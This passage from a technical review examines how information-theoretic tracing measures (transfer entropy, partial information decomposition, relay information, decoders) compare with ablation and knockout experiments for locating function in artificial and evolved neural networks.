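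An experimenter using zero ablation would conclude that $W$ suppresses the message. One using mean ablation would conclude that the message cannot pass without $W$. One using resampling and looking only at the information in $Y$ would conclude that $W$ has no role.

Suppose the task requires the gated output, so that the normal value of $Y$ is always correct. All three ablations then produce the same error rate, making the output wrong in exactly a quarter of trials. An ablation study of a gate should report both the increase in error, which shows that $W$ matters, and the change in information, which shows in which direction each replacement pushed the gate.

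The investigator can also detect $W$ by measuring information about the output instead of the stimulus. $Y$ is 1 exactly when $M=1$ and $W=0$, so the gate is a logical AND, and $M$ and $W$ each carry 0.311 bits about $Y$. But because these values are equal, they can't be used to tell the message from the gating signal.

The gating signal $W$ can also be found if it persists for one more step, so that it is present at the same time as $Y$. It then has positive flow, because $I(M;W\mid Y)=0.5-0.311=0.189$ bits. Someone who sees $Y=0$ can infer more about the message after learning whether the gate was open. A recurrent network that holds a context signal throughout a trial could therefore show flow in the gating signal after the gate has acted.

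### The limits of observation

These counterexamples are instances of a general limit. As Venkatesh and colleagues note, research on causal inference has shown that observations alone are not, in general, enough to predict the effect of an intervention. Different mechanisms can produce the same joint distribution of recorded activity but respond differently when an experimenter changes one of the variables.

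In a simple example from the 2020 paper, two units send identical signals to a third, which may use either signal alone or a mixture of both. The recordings are the same in every case, but removing one sender could stop the third unit's response completely, weaken it or leave it intact. The remaining sender can act as a backup only if the third unit uses its signal.

Unrecorded units create further ambiguity, because one of them may supply the signal that a later unit uses even when the recorded units contain enough information to explain the output without it. Venkatesh and colleagues show that some such units are probably undetectable without intervention. Experimenters can avoid this problem in an artificial network by recording every unit, but not if they record only selected parts of a large model.

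In an artificial network, the investigator can also find the dead-end unit immediately by reading the weights. Ablation can then test any prediction made from tracing. Tracing is still useful because the number of possible combined interventions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a measurement that narrows the candidates helps even if it sometimes fails. Venkatesh and colleagues pruned trained classifiers to investigate whether tracing narrows the candidates reliably.

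### Transfer entropy is not a measure of flow

Transfer entropy doesn't separate control from content, although it seems better suited to finding a gating signal because it measures one unit's influence on another without reference to the stimulus. If $M$ and $W$ are drawn afresh at every step, the transfer from $M$ to $Y$ and the transfer from $W$ to $Y$ are both 0.311 bits.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argue that transfer entropy does not measure information flow. They reserve that term for information in one process that comes solely from another process's past. In their first example, a random bit $X$ determines whether $Y$ flips, which Williams and Beer call state-dependent transfer. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit, but conditioning on $X$ first would attribute the whole bit to $Y$'s own past. The bit comes from $X$ and $Y$'s past together,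 and transfer entropy attributes it to $X$ only because the formula conditions on $Y$'s past first.

Transfer entropy can also miss an influence. Let $X$ and $Y$ be series of independent random bits, and let $Z$ be the exclusive-or of their previous values. The transfer entropy from each source to $Z$ is 0, although together they determine $Z$. Conditioning on the other source gives 1 bit for each. This conditional version, called causation entropy, detects the influence, but it counts the same joint bit once for each source.

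According to James and colleagues, the underlying mistake is to treat conditioning as only subtracting information, when it also adds synergy. They accept that transfer entropy measures how much one series helps to predict another, and reject only the interpretation that it measures something moving between units.

*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) replies that the exclusive-or problem comes from Shannon's information measures in general, not from how transfer entropy is formulated. That is a fair defence of Schreiber's formula, but it means the problem also affects mutual information and conditional mutual information. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) instead splits transfer into an intrinsic and a synergistic part, much as Williams and Beer did.

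Another objection is that transfer entropy is not defined relative to a particular message. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with Granger causality, an older, related measure of how much one series improves the prediction of another. Alice wants to send a number to Bob over a noisy line, and Bob can reply over a noiseless one. After each round, Bob sends back his current estimate and Alice sends him the remaining error. The message passes from Alice to Bob, but the Granger influence is stronger from Bob to Alice, because Bob's replies predict Alice's next transmission perfectly, while noise prevents Alice's transmissions from predicting Bob's. Measuring information flow about the message gives a more sensible result. The flow in Bob's signals grows as his estimate improves, and the flow in Alice's shrinks.

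With finite samples, the standard estimate of transfer entropy is rarely zero even for completely unrelated series, according to *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025). The paper proposes a corrected version that accounts for the information needed to specify the joint distribution. The worm study was less prone to all these errors than a study of an unfamiliar network would be, because Izquierdo and colleagues knew every connection and blocked the gap junctions to check the transfer through them.

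### No agreed measure of redundancy and synergy

James and colleagues suggest that the unique part of a transfer might measure flow if researchers could agree on how to quantify it. They still have not agreed. Liardi and colleagues list 22 properties proposed for a decomposition into redundant, unique and synergistic information, along with theorems showing that some of them are incompatible with each other.

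Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that this happens even with three properties carried over from ordinary information theory:

- No part of the decomposition is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Redundant information about a pair of targets equals the redundant information about one of them plus the redundant information about the other once the first is known.

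No decomposition can have all three, so the search for a definition that preserves every familiar property cannot succeed.

The exclusive-or relation also causes a problem with three sources. In *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) take two independent fair bits, add a third bit that is their exclusive-or, and use all three as the target. The system contains only 2 bits of entropy, but any two of the variables together determine the third and neither does alone, which gives three separate bits of synergy. For three variables, Lyu and colleagues fix this mismatch by changing which parts count towards the total. For four or more, they found pairs of systems with identical parts but different totals, so no rule that only selects and adds the standard parts can work in general.

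*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, October 2026) concerns gating directly. Gutknecht asks how to decompose information when an investigator already knows some of the sources, which he calls the context. One option is to decompose all the sources together, set aside what the context provides, and group the rest by which further sources reveal it. The other is to decompose the remaining sources separately within each context and average the results. The two options agree if and only if redundancy obeys what Gutknecht calls the source chain rule. He proves that with three or more sources, this rule cannot hold together with the requirement that no part be negative.

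In his counterexample, a context determines which of two sources carries the target. Let the target $T$ and the context $C$ be independent fair bits. When $C=0$, source $S_1$ copies $T$ and $S_2$ is fixed at 0. When $C=1$, $S_1$ is fixed at 1 and $S_2$ copies $T$. Each source alone carries 0.311 bits about $T$, but together, without the context, they carry only 0.5 bits. If no part is negative, at least $0.311+0.311-0.5=0.12$ bits must be redundant. Adding the context to each source cannot reduce this redundancy. But within either context one source is constant, so the two share nothing and the average over contexts is 0, which contradicts the 0.12-bit minimum.

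A researcher studying a gated network could therefore sort the trials by state and find no redundancy, or include the state as a third source and find at least 0.12 bits. Williams and Beer's original measure keeps every part non-negative but violates the source chain rule. Several later measures satisfy the rule but allow negative parts, which their proponents may interpret as misinformation about the target.

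Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information Decomposition*, avoid the dispute by decomposing the complete function from inputs to output, with every combination of inputs equally likely. The inputs are then independent, and the scheme needs no redundancy term. Synergy is the total information minus the sum of what the inputs provide separately. For an AND gate, the total of 0.811 bits about the output splits into 0.311 for each input and 0.189 of synergy. But the hidden units of a trained network usually do not vary independently, so the decomposition describes what the next unit could do with patterns that may never occur.

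With two sources, the joint information minus the sum of the separate informations equals synergy minus redundancy, whichever measure is used. In the worked gate, with $M$ as the target and $Y$ and $W$ as the sources, this difference is 0.189 bits. $W$ alone carries no information about $M$, so if no part of the decomposition is negative, the redundancy is zero and all 0.189 bits are synergy.

### Estimating information in a network without noise

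The examples so far used variables with only a few values. A typical artificial unit has a continuous output and no noise, and mutual information is not useful for comparing such units.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes two cases in which a layer's information about the stimulus does not indicate the layer's effect. Both occur in networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions. If the stimulus is continuous, the mutual information between the stimulus and a layer is infinite, because differences in the stimulus are preserved in arbitrarily fine variations of the layer's activity. If the stimulus has $n$ equally likely values, the layer carries the maximum possible information, $\log_2 n$ bits, whatever its weights are, because different stimuli almost always produce different activity. Since mutual information stays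 the same throughout training, it cannot show where a function is located. ReLU units behave somewhat differently because they map every negative input to zero, but the problem remains.

Investigators usually measure the information in a unit's activity by sorting that activity into bins. Suppose a stimulus is spread evenly between 0 and 1, unit A's output equals the stimulus, and unit B's output is a thousandth of it. With bins 0.02 wide, A has $\log_2 50=5.64$ bits and B has 0, because all of B's outputs fall into one bin. Halving the bin width adds 1 bit to A's score. If the investigator divides each unit's own range into 50 bins, both units have 5.64 bits. Neither choice is right in general, because a unit's influence also depends on its outgoing weight. B would have as much influence as A if its outgoing weight were a thousand times A's.

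Adding noise has a similar effect, with the noise level in place of the bin width. For a normally distributed signal with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and added normal noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$,

$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

If the signal's standard deviation is 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 3.3 bits of information, and noise of 0.01 gives 6.6. This score is more meaningful if the noise is added while the network runs instead of to the recording afterwards, because later units then receive the noisy signal and the score measures the information available to them.

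A dispute over information bottleneck theory showed how much these choices matter. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that layers first gain information during training, then lose task-irrelevant information about the input. They linked this loss, called compression, to the network's ability to generalise to new data. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that compression did not occur when they replaced a saturating activation function with ReLU, and that a network could generalise without it.

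*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) then pointed out that both sides had plotted binned estimates for deterministic networks, in which the true mutual information is infinite or constant. The falling curves therefore could not show a loss of information. The binned estimate measures clustering and falls when inputs of the same class produce increasingly similar activity, as Shwartz-Ziv himself later acknowledged in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treated binning as a way of adding noise and found compression again with estimators adapted to the activity of the hidden units.

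Binned values can still be useful for tracing despite this dispute, because clustering is a real feature of a network and an investigator may want to know how well a unit separates stimuli at a given precision. But the investigator then has to state the precision and vary it, as Izquierdo and colleagues did with 20 to 200 bins. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still lists the choice of bins, noise or another estimator as necessary for obtaining finite values.

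Low-precision networks, whose units can take only a few values, need no artificial bins, so *Information Bottleneck* (2021) calculates mutual information in them exactly. Ordinary computer numbers are also discrete, but they are so finely spaced that almost every input produces a distinct pattern and almost no information appears to be lost.

Large layers remain difficult to measure even when each unit is binary. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) estimated the entropy of random binary vectors from 1,000 samples. The estimate started to fall below the true value at about eight dimensions and levelled off near 10 bits, because 1,000 samples cannot contain more than 1,000 different patterns. Single units are much easier to measure, but synergy and flow have to be measured across sets of units.

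### Decoders and the Fano bound

A decoder avoids estimating the full distribution. The investigator trains a classifier to predict the message from a unit's activity and tests it on new trials. If the message is a fair bit and the decoder's accuracy is $a$, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information:

$$I(M;X)\ge 1-H_b(1-a)$$

where $H_b(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. An accuracy of 90% guarantees 0.53 bits, and an accuracy of 75% guarantees 0.19 bits. A better decoder gives a tighter bound.

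Venkatesh and colleagues use this method to estimate flow. They estimate the information that one unit adds to another by subtracting the estimate for the second unit alone from the estimate for the pair. But the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound, and the subtraction can give a wrong answer, as it does for the worked gate. The best decoder given only $Y$ predicts $M=1$ when $Y=1$ and $M=0$ otherwise, and is right 75% of the time. A decoder also given $W$ is always right when the gate is open and right half the time when it is closed, so its accuracy is also 75%. The subtraction therefore gives 0 bits for what $W$ adds, while the correct value is 0.189.

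The extra information makes the decoder more certain on some trials and less certain on others without changing its overall accuracy. An investigator can measure this difference by having the decoder output probabilities and scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Scored this way, an ideal decoder recovers 0.311 bits from $Y$ alone and 0.5 bits from $Y$ and $W$ together.

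A more flexible decoder is not always better for locating a function. Suppose a unit transmits the brightness of an image as a number between 0 and 1, and an investigator asks whether the third decimal digit is even. The unit's exact output determines the answer, so a sufficiently flexible decoder could recover this 1 bit of information. A decoder that only compares the output with a threshold would do little better than chance. The network has not computed whether the digit is even, and a later unit with a single threshold could not use that information.

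In a network whose input enters only at the start, processing cannot add information about the stimulus, so a sufficiently powerful decoder can recover at least as much from the raw input as from any later layer. For example, an image already contains all the information about which object it shows, though a simple decoder cannot read it. Limiting the decoder to operations that the next unit could perform brings the measurement closer to what the network can use, but information that this limited decoder can read may still have no effect on the output.

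### The choice of stimuli

Even a perfect estimate of the information a unit carries depends on which stimuli the investigator presents and how often. Suppose an experiment uses two shapes and two colours. If all four combinations are equally common, shape and colour are independent, and a unit that responds only to colour carries 0 bits of information about shape. Venkatesh and colleagues contrast this with presenting the four combinations with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Shape and colour then share 0.016 bits, so the same unit carries a small amount of information about shape. If each shape always appears in a different colour, and the two pairings are equally common, the unit carries a full bit about shape even though it responds only to colour.

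Which connections carry information also depends on the range of stimuli. Venkatesh and colleagues trace the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that splits a signal into frequencies. When the message is a choice between a flat signal of zeros and one particular repeating pattern, only half of the algorithm's network carries information about it. A different pair of signals produces different paths, and if the input can be any signal, every connection carries information. A narrow set of stimuli can therefore isolate a pathway, but the result may not generalise to other stimuli.

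The mix of states affects a gated unit in a similar way. In the worked gate, $Y$ has 0.311 bits of information about $M$ when the gate is open in half of the trials, 0.76 bits when it is open in 90%, and 0.05 bits when it is open in 10%. State-conditional information is 1 bit with the gate open and 0 bits with it closed, whatever the mix. If $W$ is correlated with the message, however, $W$ also carries information about the message, and tracing may find the gating signal because of that correlation rather than because it controls the gate.

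Missing input combinations cause a more basic problem. Bohm and colleagues describe two devices, one computing OR and the other exclusive-or, tested on every input pair except (1, 1). The recordings are identical, although exclusive-or is entirely synergistic and OR is not. Likewise, if the trials never include $W=0$, $Y$ is always 0, and every estimator gives the gated unit 0 bits.

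## Tests on small networks whose workings are known

In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows in advance which units tracing should find, so a wrong answer is hard to recognise. Researchers at Michigan State University and Dalarna University have therefore tested several information measures on networks whose construction reveals the right answer. Many of these are Markov Brains, in which each unit is either on (1) or off (0) and logic gates compute the units' next states from their present ones. A string of numbers, the genome, specifies the gates and their connections. Simulated evolution modifies the genome, and the experimenter can then read every gate in the finished network.

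### Transfer entropy in evolved logic circuits

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami began with single gates. A gate with two binary inputs can compute 16 functions. For each function, they calculated the transfer entropy from each input to the output when the inputs are independent fair bits.

| Gates | Transfer from the two inputs | Entropy of the output | Shortfall |
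|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output (2 gates) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy or invert one input (4 gates) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND, OR and their variants (8 gates) | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Exclusive-or and its inverse (2 gates) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

(All values in bits. The shortfall is the output's entropy minus the sum of the two transfers.)

Transfer entropy is exactly right for the six two-input logic gates in which at most one input matters, but it misses both inputs of exclusive-or and its inverse. For the eight AND-like gates, which are the simplest possible gated units, it detects both inputs but underestimates their joint contribution.

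The amounts of information can also mislead. If one input of an AND gate is the gate's own previous output, the transfer from the other input is 0.5 bits, while the previous output provides only 0.31 bits, even though the two inputs influence the result equally.

How much this matters depends on which gates a working circuit uses. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved Markov Brains for two tasks that require integration, since neither task can be solved from one sensor alone. In motion detection, two neighbouring sensors each detect whether a stimulus is present at two successive moments, and the circuit must classify the 16 possible patterns as motion in one direction, motion in the other or no motion. In sound localisation, a sound reaches two sensors at slightly different times, and the circuit must identify which of five angles it came from.

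Evolution produced a perfect motion detector in 98 of 100 runs and a perfect sound localiser in 71 of 100. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed one gate at a time (biologists call this a knockout) and counted a gate as essential if performance fell without it. On average, 5.2 of the 7.9 gates in a motion detector were essential, and 7.1 of the 9.1 in a sound localiser. Applying the shortfalls in the table to the essential gates gave an expected error of 0.25 bits per gate for motion detection and 0.34 for sound localisation.

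That calculation assumes fair, independent inputs, which a gate inside a working circuit rarely has. So Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also recorded every unit during every possible trial, computed the transfer entropy between all pairs of units, and treated any value above zero as a detected influence. They compared the detected influences with a map of direct influences they had derived from the gates.

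| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real influences detected | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Absent influences wrongly detected | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Correct detections per circuit | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False detections per circuit | 19.0 | 45.1 |

Only about a quarter of the influences detected in the motion circuits were real, and fewer than a fifth of those detected in the sound circuits. The false-alarm rates look low only because most pairs of units do not influence each other.

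The false alarms arose because there were so few different trials, not because of noise, which the circuits don't have. The sound task has only five trials, each recorded at four time steps, so one unit's activity can easily follow that of an unconnected unit by coincidence. Some detected influences even ran against the direction of the wiring. Repeating the trials would not help, since a deterministic circuit would produce the same recordings. Requiring a higher transfer entropy reduces the false alarms but misses more of the real influences. The worm study used 2,200 stimuli, so it was less prone to such coincidences.

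### Finding the smallest set that predicts a feature

Transfer entropy between pairs cannot detect information that only appears when several units are read together. Fragmentation analysis, which Bohm and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for it directly. The investigator chooses a feature $Y$, such as the correct output or the width of an object, and finds the smallest set of units $S$ that provides at least a fraction $\theta$ of the feature's entropy:

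$$F_\theta(Y)=\min\{|S| : I(S;Y)\ge\theta H(Y)\}$$

The size of this set is the feature's fragmentation. With $\theta=1$, the set has to predict the feature perfectly. The search tests single units first, then pairs, then triples, and can stop as soon as one set succeeds. The full version computes the information in every set and arranges the results in a matrix with a row for each feature and a column for each set, so eight memory units give 255 columns.

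The memory task that produced the exclusive-or pair described earlier has five outputs, which repeat the incoming bits after delays of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 reached perfect performance, though in different ways. The simplest network that Bohm and colleagues describe passes each bit along a chain of units, so one unit is enough to predict each output and every fragmentation is 1. In another network, predicting one output requires three units.

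The exclusive-or pair occurs in a third network. One unit holds the exclusive-or of two successive bits, $x_t\oplus x_{t+1}$, and the other holds the later bit, $x_{t+1}$. The output is the exclusive-or of the two units, which cancels the later bit and leaves the earlier one:

$$(x_t\oplus x_{t+1})\oplus x_{t+1}=x_t$$

The circuit therefore delays a bit by scrambling it and then unscrambling it. Bohm and colleagues found that such cycles were not rare. In one network, single units predict all five outputs, but such a cycle still operates among the memory units. A search limited to the outputs would miss it.

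Gradient-trained networks also reach the same performance with different circuits. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks trained independently to 100% accuracy on the same task. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set of units had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. We therefore cannot infer from perfect performance how many units a function depends on.

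When two sets of units both predict the same unit's next state, the recordings alone cannot show which set drives it. Bohm and colleagues use the wiring to rule out sets with no connection to the unit. In one network, the wiring still left two possibilities. A memory unit's next state followed from its own previous state, one sensor, and either a second sensor or another memory unit. Disconnecting each candidate in turn would have shown which one drove the memory unit, but Bohm and colleagues report no knockouts of individual units.

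Bohm and colleagues' only test by intervention was on whole networks. They made 100 mutated copies of each network that performed perfectly on a second task, block catching, and measured how much the average score fell. Scores fell more for networks with more arrows in their information-flow diagrams. This was also true of fully connected recurrent networks evolved for the same task. Those networks all have the same number of weights, so the larger drops were not due to having more places for a mutation to strike. Complicated information flow therefore predicts that a network is fragile, but not which unit will cause a failure.

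### Information that leaves the network

The block-catching task shows another way a recording can miss information that matters. A network steers a paddle at the bottom of a grid while a block two, three or four squares wide falls diagonally to the left or right. The paddle has to catch every two-square block and any three-square block moving right, and avoid the rest. Four sensors point upwards, with a blind gap in the middle, so the network has to combine readings from several moments to determine a block's width and direction.

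Bohm and colleagues expected the memory units to hold this information by the last quarter of the fall. But in the three perfect networks they present, many features of the block still could not be predicted fully from memory. In the simplest of these networks, the sensors no longer influenced behaviour at this stage, and the motors were controlled by one memory unit, which held the direction in which the paddle had to move. The network had already used the block's width to position the paddle correctly, so it no longer needed to store the width.

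Information can pass from a network into its surroundings and return later through the sensors. A unit that was vital early in a trial may also carry nothing useful by the end, even though removing it from the start would ruin performance. Tracing information at each moment, as in the worm study, accounts for such changes. But the assays in that study cut the link from movement to sensing, so they would have hidden any strategy that used the worm's position as a form of memory.

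### Relay information in a digit classifier

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a related measure to networks trained by gradient descent and compared it directly with knockouts. The task was to recognise handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The ordinary network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), a layer of 20 hidden units, and one output per digit. They trained it to 96% accuracy.

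They also built a control whose organisation they knew. They trained ten tiny networks, each with two hidden units, to distinguish one digit from the other nine. They then combined these into one network with 20 hidden units, without connecting the parts or training them further. A known pair of hidden units is therefore responsible for each digit. In the ordinary network, the units responsible for each digit aren't known in advance, so knockouts are the only check on tracing.

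Let $X_{\text{in}}$ be the correct digit and $X_{\text{out}}$ the network's answer. The relay information of a set of hidden units $Y_R$ is the information that it shares with both, given the state of the remaining hidden units $Y_0$:

$$I_R=I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}};Y_R\mid Y_0)$$

To study one digit at a time, the investigator replaces both variables with yes/no versions, such as "is it a 3?" and "did the network answer 3?". Hintze and Adami also reduced each hidden unit to two states by grouping its values into two clusters.

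Including the network's answer is meant to restrict the measure to information that reaches the output. But in an accurate network the answer almost always matches the correct digit, so a dead-end unit that detects the digit also shares information with the answer. Conditioning on $Y_0$ excludes such a unit more effectively, because the unit adds no information once the state of the units that drive the output is known.

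The search for important sets starts with all 20 units. At each step, a greedy algorithm tries removing each remaining unit and permanently discards the one whose removal loses the least information, until none are left. In the control, the resulting scores identified the pair of units responsible for each digit. In the ordinary network, the scores showed no such structure, and the units that mattered for different digits overlapped.

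### How a unit can relay information and still be dispensable

Hintze and Adami score units in two ways. A unit's essentiality is the information lost when that unit alone is removed. Its aggregated relay information is the sum of all the losses during the greedy search, up to and including the loss from its own removal.

The exclusive-or case shows the reason for adding up the losses. Removing the first unit loses the whole bit, so removing the second loses nothing more. If the second unit were scored only by the loss from its own removal, it would appear useless. Adding up the losses gives both units a score of 1 bit.

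The copy case shows the disadvantage. Removing the first copy loses nothing, because the second still holds the bit. Removing the second then loses 1 bit, so the first copy scores 0 and the second scores 1, although they are identical and the network could do without either one. A unit with a high aggregated score is important once the units discarded before it are gone, but removing it alone from the intact network may do no harm.

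Even the control contained a unit that appeared to relay information about the digit 1 but had no essentiality for it. This can happen because a detector for one digit always carries a little information about the others. If a perfect detector for 8 is active, the digit is not a 1. If it is silent, the probability of a 1 rises from one in ten to one in nine. On average, the detector provides 0.016 bits about whether the digit is a 1, compared with 0.469 bits from a perfect detector for 1. But the detector for 8 adds nothing once the state of the detector for 1 is known.

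In the ordinary network, many units had high aggregated scores but low essentiality, which suggests that much of their information was redundant. Twenty two-state units can carry up to 20 bits, but identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes only 3.32, so there was plenty of room for redundancy. Hintze and Adami measured the hidden layer's entropy and found that it was also about 3.32 bits, so the 20 units' activity fell into roughly one pattern per digit.

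*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial test system built with three pairs of components that back each other up. Removing one member of a pair has little effect, but removing both disables a whole module.

### How well relay information predicts knockout damage

For the main comparison, Hintze and Adami knocked out sets of hidden units and measured the loss of accuracy for each digit. Larger sets tend to carry more information, and removing them tends to lower accuracy more, so they accounted for set size in the analysis. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the knockout effect in the control (a correlation of at least 0.87) and at least 45% in the ordinary network (a correlation of at least 0.67).

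When a function is confined to a few units, tracing can find them and removing them confirms the result. The control network is an unusually easy case, however, because its builders had already cut every connection through which the digits could have shared hidden units. The ordinary network is more like what an investigator will usually encounter. There, relay information still helps predict which sets of units matter, but for some digits it may leave more than half of the variation in damage unexplained. A claim that a function is localised in such a network should name a set of units rather than a single unit, and should be tested by removing the whole set.

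The sets overlap heavily because they are all drawn from the same 20 units, so the very high statistical significance that Hintze and Adami report is weak evidence of how other networks would behave. They also used zero ablation, so part of the measured damage may come from setting units to an unfamiliar value rather than from losing their information. They chose 0 because the hidden units' outputs range from −1 to 1. Fixing a unit at either extreme would have no effect if it was already there and a large effect if it was at the opposite extreme.

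### Does gradient training spread information?

Hintze and Adami attribute the spread of information in the ordinary network to how it learned. Every hidden unit connects to all ten outputs, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so an error on any digit can change any hidden unit. Nothing in the training objective rewards keeping the digits separate. Simulated evolution, by contrast, changes only a few weights or gates at a time.

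Dropout, a common training technique, makes the spreading worse. It disables randomly chosen parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 100 digit classifiers, each with 20 hidden units, at each of several dropout rates. Over a wide range of rates, dropout significantly increased the overlap between the units used for different digits. They knew of no form of gradient training that concentrates information as evolution seems to.

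But evolution does not confine information in every kind of network. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) evolved Markov Brains, fully connected recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with built-in gates that control what they store, to perform a simpler version of the block-catching task. Each network had ten hidden units. They measured how much information each unit carried about a block's size, direction and position beyond what the sensors currently showed. To calculate a unit's overlap, they took the smaller of the two values for every pair of features and added the results. For example, a unit with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 bits about the three features has an overlap of $0.2+0.2+0.3=0.7$.

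Among the networks with perfect performance, overlap was lowest in the Markov Brains, higher in the LSTMs and highest in the fully connected networks. Since evolution had produced all of them, the difference must come from how the networks are built. Hintze and colleagues point out that changing one gate in a Markov Brain directly affects only the few units connected to it, while changing one weight in a densely connected network can affect the whole network.

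A fairer test of the training method keeps the architecture the same. Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, trained 50 recurrent networks by gradient descent and evolved another 50, all with 16 recurrent units. Every network learned to classify eight kinds of block perfectly. The researchers measured the transfer entropy from sets of one to 15 units to a single target unit. As the sets grew, the transfer increased more in the evolved networks. Information per source unit peaked at sets of three in the evolved networks and two in those trained by gradient descent.

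Hintze and Adami describe the evolved networks as more focused because each unit in a set transfers more information, even though the most efficient sets contained more units in these networks. The two training methods produced nearly the same distribution of weights, although evolution left more weights at zero.

The same study contains the clearest disagreement between tracing and intervention in any of these tests. Hintze and Adami added random noise to the connections from each source set to its target and measured the loss of performance. Transfer entropy did not correlate significantly with the loss for any set size, whichever way the network had been trained. The measure may be partly responsible. The target unit has only two states after binning, so the transfer can never exceed 1 bit. The experiment also provided fewer than 100 transitions between time steps, while seven two-state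 units have 128 possible joint states. For large sets, the estimate may therefore depend more on the shortage of data than on the network. But these limits do not explain the lack of a significant correlation for single units.

Evidence from image-generating networks points the other way. In Picbreeder, an online experiment, people repeatedly chose pictures they liked, and the software mutated the small networks behind them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares an evolved network that draws a skull with one trained by gradient descent to produce an almost identical image. It describes the evolved network as factored, with separate parts controlling meaningful features of the picture, and the trained network as fractured and entangled. However, the Picbreeder network evolved with no fixed target, while the other was trained to copy a finished image, so the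 difference may come from the goal as well as the search method.

These results support the claim that gradient training spreads information through densely connected networks. The evidence that evolution confines information is weaker, because the strongest examples are evolved networks that also have sparse wiring, such as the simulated worm circuit.

### The cost of searching sets

Testing every set of units quickly becomes impractical as the number of units grows. For the 20 hidden units of the digit classifier, Hintze and Adami tested all 1,048,575 non-empty sets in about 24 hours on a desktop computer. At that rate, a network with 30 hidden units would take nearly three years. The greedy algorithm needed only 210 evaluations and took about 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets had more information than the ones the greedy algorithm found.

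Hintze and Adami estimate that the greedy algorithm could analyse a network of 1,000 units in a day. That estimate depends on how the number of evaluations grows with network size, but each evaluation would probably also be slower and less accurate in a larger network.

They prove that, without redundancy, removing several units always loses at least as much information as removing the least informative one of them. With redundancy, the result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose one group of three units and another group of two each carry all the information. While both groups are intact, removing any one of the five units loses no information. If the algorithm removes a member of the pair first, it will end up with the group of three and miss the smaller solution. Following every tied choice would avoid this mistake but make the search much slower.

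The number of possible combinations also limits knockout experiments. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, could exhaustively compare single knockouts with simultaneous ones because their network, which played a simple arcade game, was small.

A greedy search based on ablation can also find the wrong circuit. *FlyHack* (2026) searches ten models of the fly's visual system, each with 604 connections, for a small set of connections that can detect motion when all the others are disabled. When the researchers set the other connections to zero, the greedy search found no sufficient set of up to 60 connections in any model. When they fixed the other connections at their average for the same stimulus, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those sets contained an unbroken path from the light-sensing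 cells to the output. The averages still contained information about the stimulus, so the supposedly disabled connections were supplying the motion signal.

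## Comparisons with ablation in trained classifiers

Researchers have mostly used image classifiers to test whether the information a unit carries predicts how much removing it harms performance. These networks learn by gradient descent, contain hundreds or thousands of units and have a task that is easy to score. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2018 to 2021, and the earliest ones seemed to contradict each other.

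### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied three classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The two larger networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position of an image. Morcos and colleagues treated each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) as one unit.

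They scored every unit for class selectivity. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average output for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average output for all the other classes,

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. Units were then set to zero one at a time to measure how much the network's error rose.

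A unit's selectivity predicted very little about the damage caused by ablating it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

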